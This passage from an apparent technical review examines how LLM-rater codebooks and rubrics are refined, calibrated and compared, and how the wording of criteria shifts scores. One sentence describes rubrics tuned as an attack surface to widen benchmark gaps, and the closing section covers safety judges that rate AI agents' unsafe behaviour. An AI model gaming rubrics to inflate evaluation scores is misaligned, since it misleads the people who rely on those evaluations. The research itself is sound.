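The gains from the new instructions and the new rubric also overlap. On story engagement, the new instructions alone raised tau by 0.069, the new rubric alone by 0.077, and both together by 0.077, which suggests that they supply much the same information. Adding the second change did lower the MSE further. A researcher with little time could therefore read the original codebook and rewrite only the weaker half.

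On summary consistency, the new instructions lowered the MSE from 2.861 to 2.405, while tau hardly changed. The models ranked the summaries about as well as before, but their scores were closer to people's.

### Whether more traces help

Zhang and colleagues tested four numbers of traces for story engagement, and tau stayed between 0.363 and 0.396. They describe tau as improving and then leveling off around their usual number, the second smallest of the four.

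The results don't show a clear plateau. Tau is highest at the third setting and lowest at the largest, while ICC3 and MSE are best at the second. The four taus have a standard deviation of 0.014, so ordinary variation between generated codebooks could explain the whole pattern. Repeating each setting with several random samples of traces would show whether the number of traces matters.

The test is more informative about the original codebook. Even the worst of the four settings beat it by 0.060, about four times that standard deviation. The paper reports nine rewritten versions of the engagement codebook, including partial rewrites and those from other trace sources, and all nine beat the original. One came from explanations that a model wrote after being told the score. The original was evidently easy to improve, and perhaps any competent rewrite would have improved it.

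### Rewriting without matched traces

All the comparisons so far use the original codebook as the baseline. They show that the complete procedure helps, but they can't separate the effects of having a capable model rewrite the text, making the text longer and more specific, and adding information from human scores through the matched traces. The most obvious missing control is to give the same model the original codebook and ask for a clearer one, without any traces. Neither this comparison nor an independent replication appears to have been published, so the evidence comes from related experiments.

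The closest study is by Han and Kim, who had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite rubrics once, without traces or human scores. On SummEval, the average tau changed by 0.000, with a 95% interval from −0.016 to 0.015. On sets of medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, agreement with people changed by less than 0.01. DeepSeek-R1 traces raised tau by 0.022 and 0.050 on the two SummEval tasks that Zhang and colleagues used.

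This suggests that rewording alone achieves little. However, the prompt told Claude not to add new constructs, whereas the trace-based procedure adds detail. A fairer control would let the model add any steps and features.

Han and Kim also tested a rewrite that used models' reasoning but no human scores. Five models rated sample texts and gave short rationales, which Claude used to rewrite the clauses the models had disagreed on. Tau on SummEval changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so model reasoning had no detectable benefit here without a filter for human agreement. Han and Kim point out that this procedure can't show which of several readings the human raters intended, and they recommend using a small set of human labels to decide.

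Rewriting without traces did better in other experiments. Hsu, Ugbala and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesized Annotation Guidelines are Knowledge-Lite Boosters for Clinical Information Extraction*, had language models write guidelines for marking items such as events and time expressions in clinical text, with almost no human input. Compared with having no guidelines, this improved strict F1, which counts only exact matches, by 25.86%, 4.36%, 0.20% and 7.75% on four benchmarks. On most tasks, the guidelines did as well as human-written ones or slightly better.

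A model can therefore write good guidelines from its own knowledge when the task has familiar categories. It has probably seen many descriptions of a time expression, for example, but is less likely to guess what crowdworkers meant by an engaging story. Having no guidelines is also an easier baseline to beat than a short codebook.

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) edited rubrics for student essays without using traces. The human raters had used the original rubric. The edited version for the models added context and three example essays with high, medium and low scores. The table shows tau for one argumentative essay question, with the models scoring each quality separately in both conditions.

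| Quality | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, edited | Llama 3.1 70B, original | Llama 3.1 70B, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organisation | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

GPT-4o gained 0.086 on average, slightly more than the 0.070 that DeepSeek-R1 traces added on a different set of essays. Three scored examples and some context can evidently produce a gain of that size. But the same edits made Llama slightly worse, by 0.020 on average, with significant losses on organisation, word choice and sentence fluency. Results from a single rater would have been misleading, which is a reason to value Zhang and colleagues' use of four raters.

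People can also clarify a codebook themselves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 13 models with three doctoral students on texts from 14 political science studies. When the researchers clarified an underspecified codebook, agreement rose both among the students and between the students and the more capable models.

That gain has a different cause from the gain in the table of eight tasks. In the political science study, people and models both used the clarified codebook, so they could converge on a new definition. The human scores in HANNA and SummEval were given years ago under other instructions and are fixed. A refined codebook raises agreement with those scores only if it better matches how those raters scored, so a codebook that defines complexity more clearly could still lower tau.

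*Improving LLM-based event extraction with annotation guidelines* covers event extraction, the task of marking the events that a text mentions. Detailed guidelines raised F1 by nearly seven percent on the dataset they were written for. On two other datasets that followed the guidelines less closely, performance dropped as the instructions became more specific.

For story complexity, this suggests a control in which the four raters use the HANNA workers' own feature-counting scale, which requires no traces, labels or rewriting. That scale didn't help the much weaker models that Chhun and colleagues tested in 2024. But if current models did as well with it as with the refined codebook, the traces would have added nothing on this task.

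### Other ways to use the same labels

The human scores may matter more than the reasoning attached to them. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search topic. Sixteen human labels per topic raised the system's agreement with people (alpha) by 0.096 to 0.166. More than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The labels also removed most of the system's bias towards high grades. According to the paper, the labels probably helped because the guidelines don't specify where the human assessors drew the lines between grades.

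Matched traces also contain this information, but a five-level rubric needs at least 250 scored texts. A useful control would add one or two scored texts per level to the original codebook as examples, without changing its wording. If that raised tau as much as refining the codebook does, it would save thousands of model calls.

Human ratings can also help correct how a rubric weighs different qualities. When *SPLICE* optimised a rubric against such ratings, the new text marked two of the rated dimensions as "descriptive only" and included an instruction that low scores on them must not reduce the overall score. The original rubric made no such distinction. A model rewriting it for clarity alone would have no evidence that people weighed the dimensions unequally.

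The most important alternative to test on the same labels is revising the codebook from scoring errors. The two approaches can't be ranked by their published gains, which are on different tasks and measures. Zhang and colleagues consider automatic prompt optimisation beyond the scope of their paper, but suggest it could start from their codebook. A better starting point may not lead to a better result. When Harada and colleagues revised essay rubrics from errors, a rubric that started as one line ended up ahead of the detailed human one on both datasets.

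A fair comparison would give both methods the same 250 scored texts and the same number of model calls. It would also run the error-based method twice, starting once from the original codebook and once from the trace-based one. If both runs ended at the same tau, the traces would have saved at most some rounds of revision.

### Calibrating the original scores

Calibration could reproduce the drop in MSE from 2.025 to 1.645 more easily than any other result, even though the drop looks like the stronger result. If people rate stories from 1 to 5 and use all five scores equally often, a rater who gives every story a 3 without reading it has squared errors of 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, and an MSE of 2. With the original codebook, the models had an MSE of 2.044 on story engagement, 2.861 on summary consistency and 3.121 on summary fluency, so by this measure they may have been worse than a rater who gave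 every text a 3.

The refined codebooks don't eliminate disagreement with people. With DeepSeek-R1 traces, the MSE on the two news tasks is still 2.591 and 2.203. A rater that always gives the average human score has an MSE equal to the variance of the human scores, so the exact comparison with this constant rater depends on how people used the scale. If their scores cluster around a few values, the constant rater does even better.

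Calibration can do at least as well as the constant rater if there are enough labels. With the best linear mapping, the MSE is

V(1 − r²),

where V is the variance of the human scores and r is the Pearson correlation between the model's scores and the human ones. For example, if V is 1.5 and r is 0.4, the MSE is 1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26. The refined engagement codebook reached 1.525. These values of V and r are only an illustration, but they show that calibrating the original scores could lower the MSE further than a new codebook did.

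A refined codebook could still help after calibration if it improves the correlation. In the same example, raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the calibrated MSE from 1.26 to about 1.13. The model would distinguish the texts better, but the improvement would be much smaller than in the uncalibrated figures. The rise in tau is better evidence of such an improvement because calibration can hardly change tau.

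*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* shows how to run this kind of control. In one experiment, adding human-rated examples to the prompt improved two fine-tuned models' correlation with human ratings. To test whether the examples only corrected how the models used the scale, the paper also rescaled the scores the models gave without examples. Rescaling worked better with more human ratings but never matched the examples, so the examples did more than correct the use of the scale. The experiment measured correlation, so it doesn't show how rescaling affects MSE.

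The same check on the eight rating tasks would need no new human scores, because the texts used to build each refined codebook could also be used to fit a linear mapping for the original codebook. For this, 250 texts would be more than enough.

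## Whether refined codebooks make different models agree

If a codebook is clear, raters who have never discussed it should still give a text similar scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how well their four raters agreed with one another, without using the human scores. The table shows ICC3, which ignores consistent differences in how harshly raters score. The rows are sorted by the change in ICC3 with DeepSeek-R1 traces, from the largest rise to the only fall. An asterisk marks a statistically significant rise.

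| Task | Original | DeepSeek-R1 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary consistency | 0.405 | 0.501* | 0.417 |
| Story complexity | 0.613 | 0.700 | 0.771* |
| Chatbot correctness | 0.578 | 0.649* | 0.628* |
| Summary fluency | 0.352 | 0.395 | 0.370 |
| Student essays | 0.560 | 0.602* | 0.554 |
| Translation | 0.633 | 0.672* | 0.689* |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.615 | 0.636* | 0.604 |
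| Story engagement | 0.883 | 0.810 | 0.823 |
| Average | 0.580 | 0.621 | 0.607 |

Agreement rose on seven of the eight tasks with DeepSeek-R1 traces and on five with gpt-oss-120b traces. Only translation and chatbot correctness gained significantly with both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that refinement helps most where the criteria are relatively objective. Story complexity doesn't fit this conclusion well, since it had the largest rise in the table, 0.158 with gpt-oss-120b traces. Rating complexity may, however, be partly a matter of counting a story's elements, which is more objective than judging whether it engages a reader.

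### Why agreement fell on story engagement

On story engagement, the four models agreed less with each other under both refined codebooks, although they agreed more with people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original codebook had produced "high but superficial agreement" through a bias that all four models shared, and that more detailed guidance weakened this bias. They did not test this explanation. They also tested only for increases in agreement, so their significance test can't show whether the fall is larger than chance would produce.

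A shared bias of this kind has to favour some stories over others, because a bias that lowered every score equally would not affect ICC3. For example, all four models might mark down stories for stopping abruptly when people don't mind abrupt endings.

The rival explanation is that longer guidance gives models more to interpret, and they interpret it differently. To compare the two explanations, suppose that the variance of a model's scores across stories has three independent parts. Q follows the human scores, B is a bias that all the models share, and E is particular to one model. Then

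agreement among models = (Q + B) / (Q + B + E)

correlation with people = √(Q / (Q + B + E)).

The table uses invented values to show what each explanation predicts.

| Situation | Q | B | E | Among models | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original codebook | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Less shared bias | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| More room for interpretation | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
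| More room for interpretation, but also better guidance | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Weakening the shared bias lowers agreement among models and raises agreement with people, as happened on engagement. Extra room for interpretation can't explain this result alone, because it would also have lowered agreement with people. The refined complexity codebook is also longer than the original, yet the models agreed more when using it. But the last row shows the same pattern as engagement with the shared bias unchanged. The new wording could have helped each model follow the human scores while also giving the models more to disagree about.

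ICC3 could have fallen without any new disagreement between the models. It compares the variation between stories, M, with the remaining variation between raters, R. With four raters, M = 31 and R = 1 give an ICC3 of 0.88. If the new codebook led all four models to use a narrower range of scores, so that M fell to 18 while R stayed at 1, ICC3 would fall to 0.81, which is almost exactly the observed change.

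A researcher could settle much of this with the individual scores by reporting M and R separately, then removing from each model's scores whatever the human scores predict and measuring how strongly the remainders correlate across models. The part of the remainders that models have in common would be smaller if they shared less bias, while more room for interpretation would enlarge the part specific to each model. Noise in the human scores can also make the remainders correlate, but HANNA's three scores per story would help estimate that noise.

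A further experiment could have each model score the stories several times. The raters ran at a temperature of 1.0, so some of their disagreement is random, but a real difference in interpretation would recur from run to run. Another experiment could give the models the original codebook, padded with restatements of its rules to the length of the refined one. If agreement fell by as much, length would be the likely cause.

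### Agreement without validity

The story complexity results show most clearly the risk of judging a codebook by how well models agree. The codebook from gpt-oss-120b traces produced the largest rise in agreement among models, yet it was the only one in the main comparison that lowered Kendall's tau with people. With the DeepSeek-R1 codebook, the models agreed less with each other (0.700 against 0.771) but ranked the stories much more as people did. A researcher who had no human scores and relied on agreement among models would have chosen the gpt-oss-120b codebook over the better DeepSeek-R1 one.

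Across the eight tasks, the average ICC3 between a model and the human scores rose from 0.388 with the original codebooks to 0.429 with those refined using DeepSeek-R1 traces. Agreement among models rose by the same amount, 0.041, so the models still agreed with each other much more than with people, by the same margin as before.

When Han and Kim had Claude rewrite the codebook clauses on which models disagreed, the five models agreed more with each other. Krippendorff's alpha among them rose by 0.069, with a 95% interval from 0.046 to 0.092. Agreement with SummEval's experts did not detectably change.

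They also had Claude rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest of the rubric. The models then agreed with each other about as much as they had with the original rubric. Their averaged scores had a tau of 0.516 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.494 after the targeted rewrite. That difference is barely distinguishable from chance, but it gives no sign that settling the models' disagreements brought their scores closer to the experts'.

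*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* measures how much models' agreement with each other can differ from their agreement with people. Five models and three human raters scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Quality | Two models | Model and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
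| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On linguistic acceptability, the models agreed with each other as much as people did, but agreement between a model and a person was only 58% of that between two people. Agreement among models therefore doesn't show that they can replace human raters. On task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can check, agreement between a model and a person was 88% of that between two people.

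The comparison depends on using single raters throughout. When the paper correlates each model with the average of the three people instead, the correlation for task quality rises from 0.418 to 0.519, which is higher than the correlation between two people. An average is less noisy than one person's score, so it is easier to correlate with. Zhang and colleagues compare models with a median or another combined score, which gives their models the same advantage.

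Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no reasoning. On all seven datasets with ordered rating levels, the four raters agreed with each other more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, the source of Zhang and colleagues' chatbot tasks, the average QWK was 0.66 between raters and 0.31 between raters and the human labels.

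They then took Jev's 12 most confident errors in each set. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be about 50%, even allowing for how often each model gives that wrong answer to similar items.

Averaging several models therefore removes less error than it seems to. In the invented example with the original codebook, averaging an unlimited number of models would eliminate E but leave B, and the correlation with people's ratings would rise only from 0.58 to 0.61. Rao and Callison-Burch found no case in which the median verdict of several raters was significantly more accurate than the best single rater's.

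Some shared errors may come from the codebook rather than the models. In a set of essays by English learners, human raters gave the top two levels to 36% of items, while Jev and the three language models gave them to at most about 4%. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria leave out. Rao and Callison-Burch propose giving the same criteria to untrained human readers. If those readers also score too low, the criteria lack something that a better codebook could supply. If they score as the original raters did, the models probably share a bias from their training, which new wording is less certain to remove.

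Disagreement among models can still show where a codebook needs work, as it did for the nursing reflections. Agreement doesn't help find such problems unless someone has compared a sample of the models' labels with human labels.

### Whether a codebook written by one model serves another

None of the four raters that Zhang and colleagues tested had produced the reasoning used to refine the codebooks, so the average gains show that some of the benefit carries over between models. But the averages don't show whether DeepSeek V3.1 gained more than Claude from another DeepSeek model's reasoning. If it did, that would suggest that a codebook works best for models in the same family as the one that produced it.

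Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) studied this kind of transfer in *Learning to Judge*, using a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote their own criteria, definitions and scales from a description of each task, then scored texts with them. Siro and colleagues conclude that each model develops its own "evaluation dialect" and that models interpret their own rubrics best, human rubrics moderately well and other models' rubrics least consistently.

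Their results support only part of this. They measured consistency by checking whether a model gave the same scores with and without example ratings in its prompt. Averaged over the five models and four datasets, the scores matched 69% of the time with the model's own rubric and 71% with the human one. By this measure, models were no more consistent with their own rubrics than with the human ones.

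How well criteria transferred between models depended heavily on the task. When other models applied Llama's criteria to chatbot dialogue, ICC was between 0.73 and 0.81. With GPT-4o's criteria, it ranged from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. On summaries of biomedical papers, ICC was below 0.2 for every criterion from either model.

The biomedical result may not depend much on who wrote the rubric. The models' scores for those summaries also correlated poorly with human scores when the models used the human rubric, with correlations from −0.09 to 0.30. The models may have lacked the knowledge to judge accuracy or terminology, however the rubric was worded. All five models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

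*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that one rubric can serve many raters. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of AI responses, chosen to be hard. In many pairs, the worse response is longer or looks more professional. Experts wrote a checklist for each instruction without seeing the responses. The table shows how often five of the seven models tested picked the response that people preferred.

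| Rater | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

For all seven models, human-written checklists outperformed the models' own by 22 to 28 percentage points. Neither sampling more self-written rubrics nor refining them repeatedly closed the gap. So models from several companies could apply the same good criteria, even though they struggled to write them.

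One instruction asked for Java code to convert SQL queries to MongoDB queries "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human checklist required the response to admit this and state which cases it covered. The model's checklist required specific libraries and design patterns. Using the model's checklist, the rater rejected the response people preferred, which admitted the problem and offered a limited solution.

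The models in these results wrote their criteria without any human judgements of the responses. Zhang and colleagues' procedure uses human scores to select its traces, so the gap of 22 to 28 points is not an estimate of how far their codebooks fall short. A checklist for one instruction is also much more specific than one five-level scale used for every story, and probably easier to apply.

A model-written rubric can transfer well too. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a collection of rubrics trained with gpt-oss-120b as the rater and then frozen. Five raters, including models from DeepSeek and Qwen, all did better on RubricBench with this collection than with their own rubrics. Average accuracy was 80.6% with the collection, 57.3% with self-written rubrics and 57.4% with none. A rubric's faults can also transfer. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) tuned rubrics on one small model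 to widen the gap between its performance on a benchmark and its performance on the intended texts. The same rubrics also widened that gap for other models.

### Editing texts to compare rubrics

Two rubrics can give correlated scores and still reward different things. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, test for this by editing a response until it passes or fails every item in one rubric, then scoring it with the other. They define transfer as the net number of items that change in the second rubric, divided by the number that could have changed. For example, if a response fails four items in an expert-written rubric, and editing it to satisfy a model-written rubric fixes one of them, the transfer is 25%.

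One study compared expert rubrics for 105 health questions with rubrics written by Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5. Answers edited to fail a model-written rubric also failed 55% to 70% of the expert items they had previously passed. Editing answers to pass a model-written rubric had a much smaller effect. Only Opus 5's rubrics led to a significant gain, with the edited answers passing 11% of the expert items they had previously failed.

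This asymmetry may partly reflect how easy it is to ruin an answer. An edit that breaks every item in one checklist probably removes content that any sensible checklist would require. The low transfer from improvements still matters if people use a model-written rubric as a target, because they could improve their answers by its standard and barely improve them by the experts' standard. The experiment compares rubrics under one scoring model, so it doesn't show whether a rubric works equally well for different raters.

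The same method would also work for refined codebooks. A researcher could edit stories until they score one level higher under the complexity codebook refined from DeepSeek-R1 traces, then score them with the codebook refined from gpt-oss-120b traces. If the second set of scores hardly changed, the two codebooks would be measuring different things under the same name. Human raters would have to judge which codebook was closer to what they meant by complexity.

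### Retesting when the rater changes

A team that replaces its rater model needs to retest its refined codebook. Huynh and colleagues tested edits to essay rubrics that helped GPT-4o but made Llama slightly worse. Even an update within the same model family can shift scores when the rubric is unchanged.

The test needs human-scored texts that were not used to write the codebook. The new model should score them with both the original and the refined versions. A newer model may already apply the original correctly, so the refined wording could add nothing or even distort its scores. The team also has to refit any calibration mapping.

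Checking the new model only against the old one's ratings, without human scores, would keep a long-running series of scores consistent. However, it would count errors that both models make as successes and penalise the new model for correcting the old one's mistakes.

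## How wording, order and extra criteria change the scores

Scores can also shift when the rater model stays the same and only the codebook's text changes. A refined codebook is longer than the original and contains more criteria, so a rater has more to overlook or misapply. The same procedure could also have produced many other codebooks. Zhang and colleagues' method samples its traces at random, so a second run would produce different wording.

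A good average can hide this instability. Suppose a rater scores ten stories and matches the human scores on stories 1 to 6 with one version of a codebook, and on stories 5 to 10 with another. It is right 60% of the time with either version, but it gives different scores to eight of the ten stories.

A stable rater should give the same scores when the codebook's wording changes but its meaning doesn't, and different scores when the meaning changes. Researchers need to test both, since a rater that ignored the codebook would pass the first test.

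### Reversing a criterion

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether an LLM judge's verdicts change when a criterion's meaning changes. It used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote criteria that a good response should meet. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether a response met one of these criteria. Another small model, Mistral-7B, then rewrote the criterion to reverse its meaning, and Qwen judged the same response again. The table shows the results for about 1,000 responses each from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama.

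| Verdicts on the original and reversed criteria | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| One met, one unmet | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Both unmet | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Both met | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Bagaria and colleagues expected every verdict to reverse, so they count the second and third rows as failures. But some of the "both unmet" verdicts may be correct. For example, a response that never mentions doctors meets neither "advises seeing a doctor" nor the reversed criterion "advises against seeing a doctor". The verdict must reverse only if the second criterion is a strict negation, such as "does not advise seeing a doctor". The "both met" verdicts are wrong with either kind of reversal, and they are rare.

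A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the response. Mistral-7B wrote one response to meet each criterion and one to violate it. Qwen gave the expected verdicts on both responses in 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs and the opposite verdicts in 17.8%. It passed 59% of the responses written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it. Qwen was therefore only slightly sensitive to whether a response met the criterion, unless many of Mistral's responses did not meet or violate the criterion as they were supposed to.

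Both models have about seven billion parameters and were already old in 2026. Bagaria and colleagues also ran them at a temperature of 1.0 and did not report how often Qwen gave different verdicts on identical input. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about current large models. However, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in tests of 13 raters, including general models and specialised safety models. These raters seldom changed their verdicts when a prompt defined safety differently from their default. A refined codebook may have just as little effect where its rules conflict with a model's default behaviour.

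Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the criterion's text, without the conversation or the response. Its balanced accuracy on new criteria was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the responses. Guessing would give 0.5. Criteria that were longer or contained words such as "fails" or "not" were more likely to get an "unmet" verdict.

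This doesn't prove that Qwen was judging the criterion instead of the response. Few responses will give the exact starting dose of a drug, while many will suggest seeing a doctor, so even a perfect rater's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria. Bagaria and colleagues ran the reversal experiments because of this possibility. It would be more direct to train the same classifier on physicians' verdicts about the same responses. If it predicted Qwen's verdicts much better than the physicians', the difficulty of the criteria could not fully explain why Qwen's verdicts were predictable.

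### Judging several criteria at once

A rater can judge each criterion in a separate call or, more cheaply, judge them all in one. The verdict on a criterion should be the same either way. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (August 2026) measures how often the verdict differs, a problem it calls rubric interference.

On HealthBench, 88.7% of Qwen3-32B's individual verdicts were the same in both settings, but only 36% of conversations had every verdict unchanged. If each of ten verdicts has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten will do so only 30% of the time. Repeated runs with the same criteria agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of the difference between settings.

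The paper uses four operations to find out what causes the changes:

- Expansion compares the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict when the rater judges the full list.
- Subsetting compares verdicts from a small set of criteria with those from a larger set that contains it.
- Reordering shuffles the list.
- Noise injection adds criteria from unrelated conversations.

Interference grew with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Reordering the criteria left all of Qwen3-14B's scores unchanged for only 26% of responses, and adding unrelated criteria left all of Qwen3-32B's scores unchanged for only 20%.

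In one example, a response filled in a blank about business ethics with a plausible but imprecise term and cited no source. The rater gave it 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when judging the two criteria separately, but 4 and 2 when judging them together. The rater's explanation also became harsher. It had called the idea accurate but unsupported, and now wrote only that the response gave no evidence.

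One likely cause is that a model writing about one criterion can draw on what it has just written about another. Models may also fail to separate the criteria internally. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, studied this in 25 small open models that scored English exam answers. They compared each model's internal activity on good answers with its activity on versions made worse in one respect, such as grammar. They treated the difference as a "direction" for that criterion and adjusted the activity along it to see how the score changed. For an answer with damaged grammar, adjusting the grammar direction changed the score only about 2% more than adjusting a different one, such as vocabulary. None of the models had been trained to follow instructions, so a chat model might separate the criteria better.

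The interference paper's remedy is SARA, a method that trains the rater to give the same verdicts when it judges criteria together as when it judges them separately.

1. The model judges all the criteria together and writes an analysis of each.
2. A program splits the text into one segment per criterion.
3. A slowly updated copy of the model processes each segment with only the relevant criterion in its prompt, and calculates how likely each word is.
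4. Training moves the first model's word probabilities towards the copy's. A second term in the training objective preserves the format and the verdicts' place in it.

During training, the program also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones. The table shows the share of responses for which separate and joint verdicts matched on every criterion, before and after training. FLASK tests general instruction-following, with three criteria per response.

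| Rater | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

SARA made the raters more consistent in most cases but not clearly more accurate. On HealthBench, agreement between joint verdicts and GPT-4.1, the paper's reference rater, fell by four percentage points for Qwen3-8B and rose by three for Llama. The paper doesn't compare the verdicts with human ones. It acknowledges that a related criterion can sometimes provide useful context, which SARA would teach the model to ignore.

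The method requires access to a model's weights. Users of proprietary models can avoid interference by judging each criterion in a separate call, which costs more. Interference matters most for a team that puts codebooks for several qualities into one prompt, such as all six HANNA criteria. The results apply less directly to a codebook for complexity alone, which asks for only one score. But the refined version that Zhang and colleagues print contains stray instructions about engagement, which resemble the irrelevant criteria in the noise test.

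### Whether more detail helps

Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models score the 12,100 essays in TOEFL11 with the original 375-word rubric, a 78-word version and no rubric. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B did better with the long rubric than the short one, but by less than 0.01 in QWK. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant difference between the two. All three did better with either rubric than with none. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse as the rubric became more detailed, because its scores rose and moved further from the experts'.

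The comparison may have missed some benefits of a more detailed rubric. Yoshida converted the models' scores to low, medium and high to match the experts' labels. Both 4 and 5 counted as high, so a longer rubric that helped a model distinguish a 4 from a 5 would have shown no gain. Newer models may also make better use of long instructions.

A criterion that looks sensible can still lower a model's agreement with human raters. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists for judging AI responses. They then removed one item at a time and measured whether the score from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, moved closer to the human score. For example, if people gave a response 3.0 and the model gave it 3.6 with the full checklist but 3.4 without one item, that item would count as harmful.

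In checklists that lowered agreement with people, about 40% of items were harmful by this measure. Most had only a small effect, so many could be due to chance. The measure also penalises any item that raises a score that is already too high, even if the item describes a real strength. When Furuhashi and colleagues read a sample of the harmful items, they judged more than 85% usable, and 77% of these matched criteria that people had written. So reading a refined codebook is not enough to find the rules that make its scores worse.

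They also tried using checklists only where a model's repeated scores varied. This often helped when models chose the better of two responses, but brought no significant gain when models scored each response separately, which is the task most codebooks are for.

More specific criteria helped raters in *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026), which compared four levels of detail on HealthBench: no rubric, five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared across many conversations, and criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. The test was whether raters preferred a physician's response to a deliberately bad one. They did best with the conversation-specific criteria. With general criteria, they often passed both responses, which produced ties.

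This was an easy test for specific criteria, because a model wrote each bad response to satisfy criteria from unrelated conversations. Such a response would easily fail a criterion about complications during labour. Distinguishing a fairly complex story from a very complex one is harder. Dhole and Agichtein also had the raters judge each criterion separately, which keeps the criteria from interfering with each other, whereas a refined codebook puts all its guidance in one prompt.

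Their generated rubrics also repeated criteria. One rubric rewarded a response for recommending transfer to a better-equipped hospital and separately penalised it for failing to do so. If a rater adds up the points, this advice counts twice. A codebook built from critiques could likewise list depth, development and elaboration as three separate strengths.

Poor criteria can make an LLM rater less accurate than no criteria. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics cites research in which GPT-4o's accuracy in choosing the better of two responses fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with simple model-generated rubrics. It is therefore worth testing each new rule by removing it on its own and checking whether the rater's agreement with people falls across a large set of texts.

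### Measured rates of unsafe behaviour

Safety benchmarks use LLM raters to measure how often AI systems behave unsafely, so a change in a rater's instructions can change the published rate. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this on records of AI agents at work. A rater read each record with a written safety policy and judged the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. A model then reworded the policy, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved its meaning in six respects, including scope, exceptions and how much risk it allowed.

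Some verdicts change when the same prompt is run again. To measure this baseline, Weng and colleagues ran the original prompt three times. They then subtracted the rate of change between these runs from the rate for each kind of rewrite. The table shows the baseline and the additional changes caused by each kind, as percentages of verdicts. A negative number means fewer changes than the baseline.

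| Rater | Baseline | New sentence structure | New vocabulary | Exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Claude and DeepSeek, while changing the sentence structure had the largest effect on Gemini. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model tested, changed no more verdicts when the prompt was rewritten than when it was given the same prompt again.

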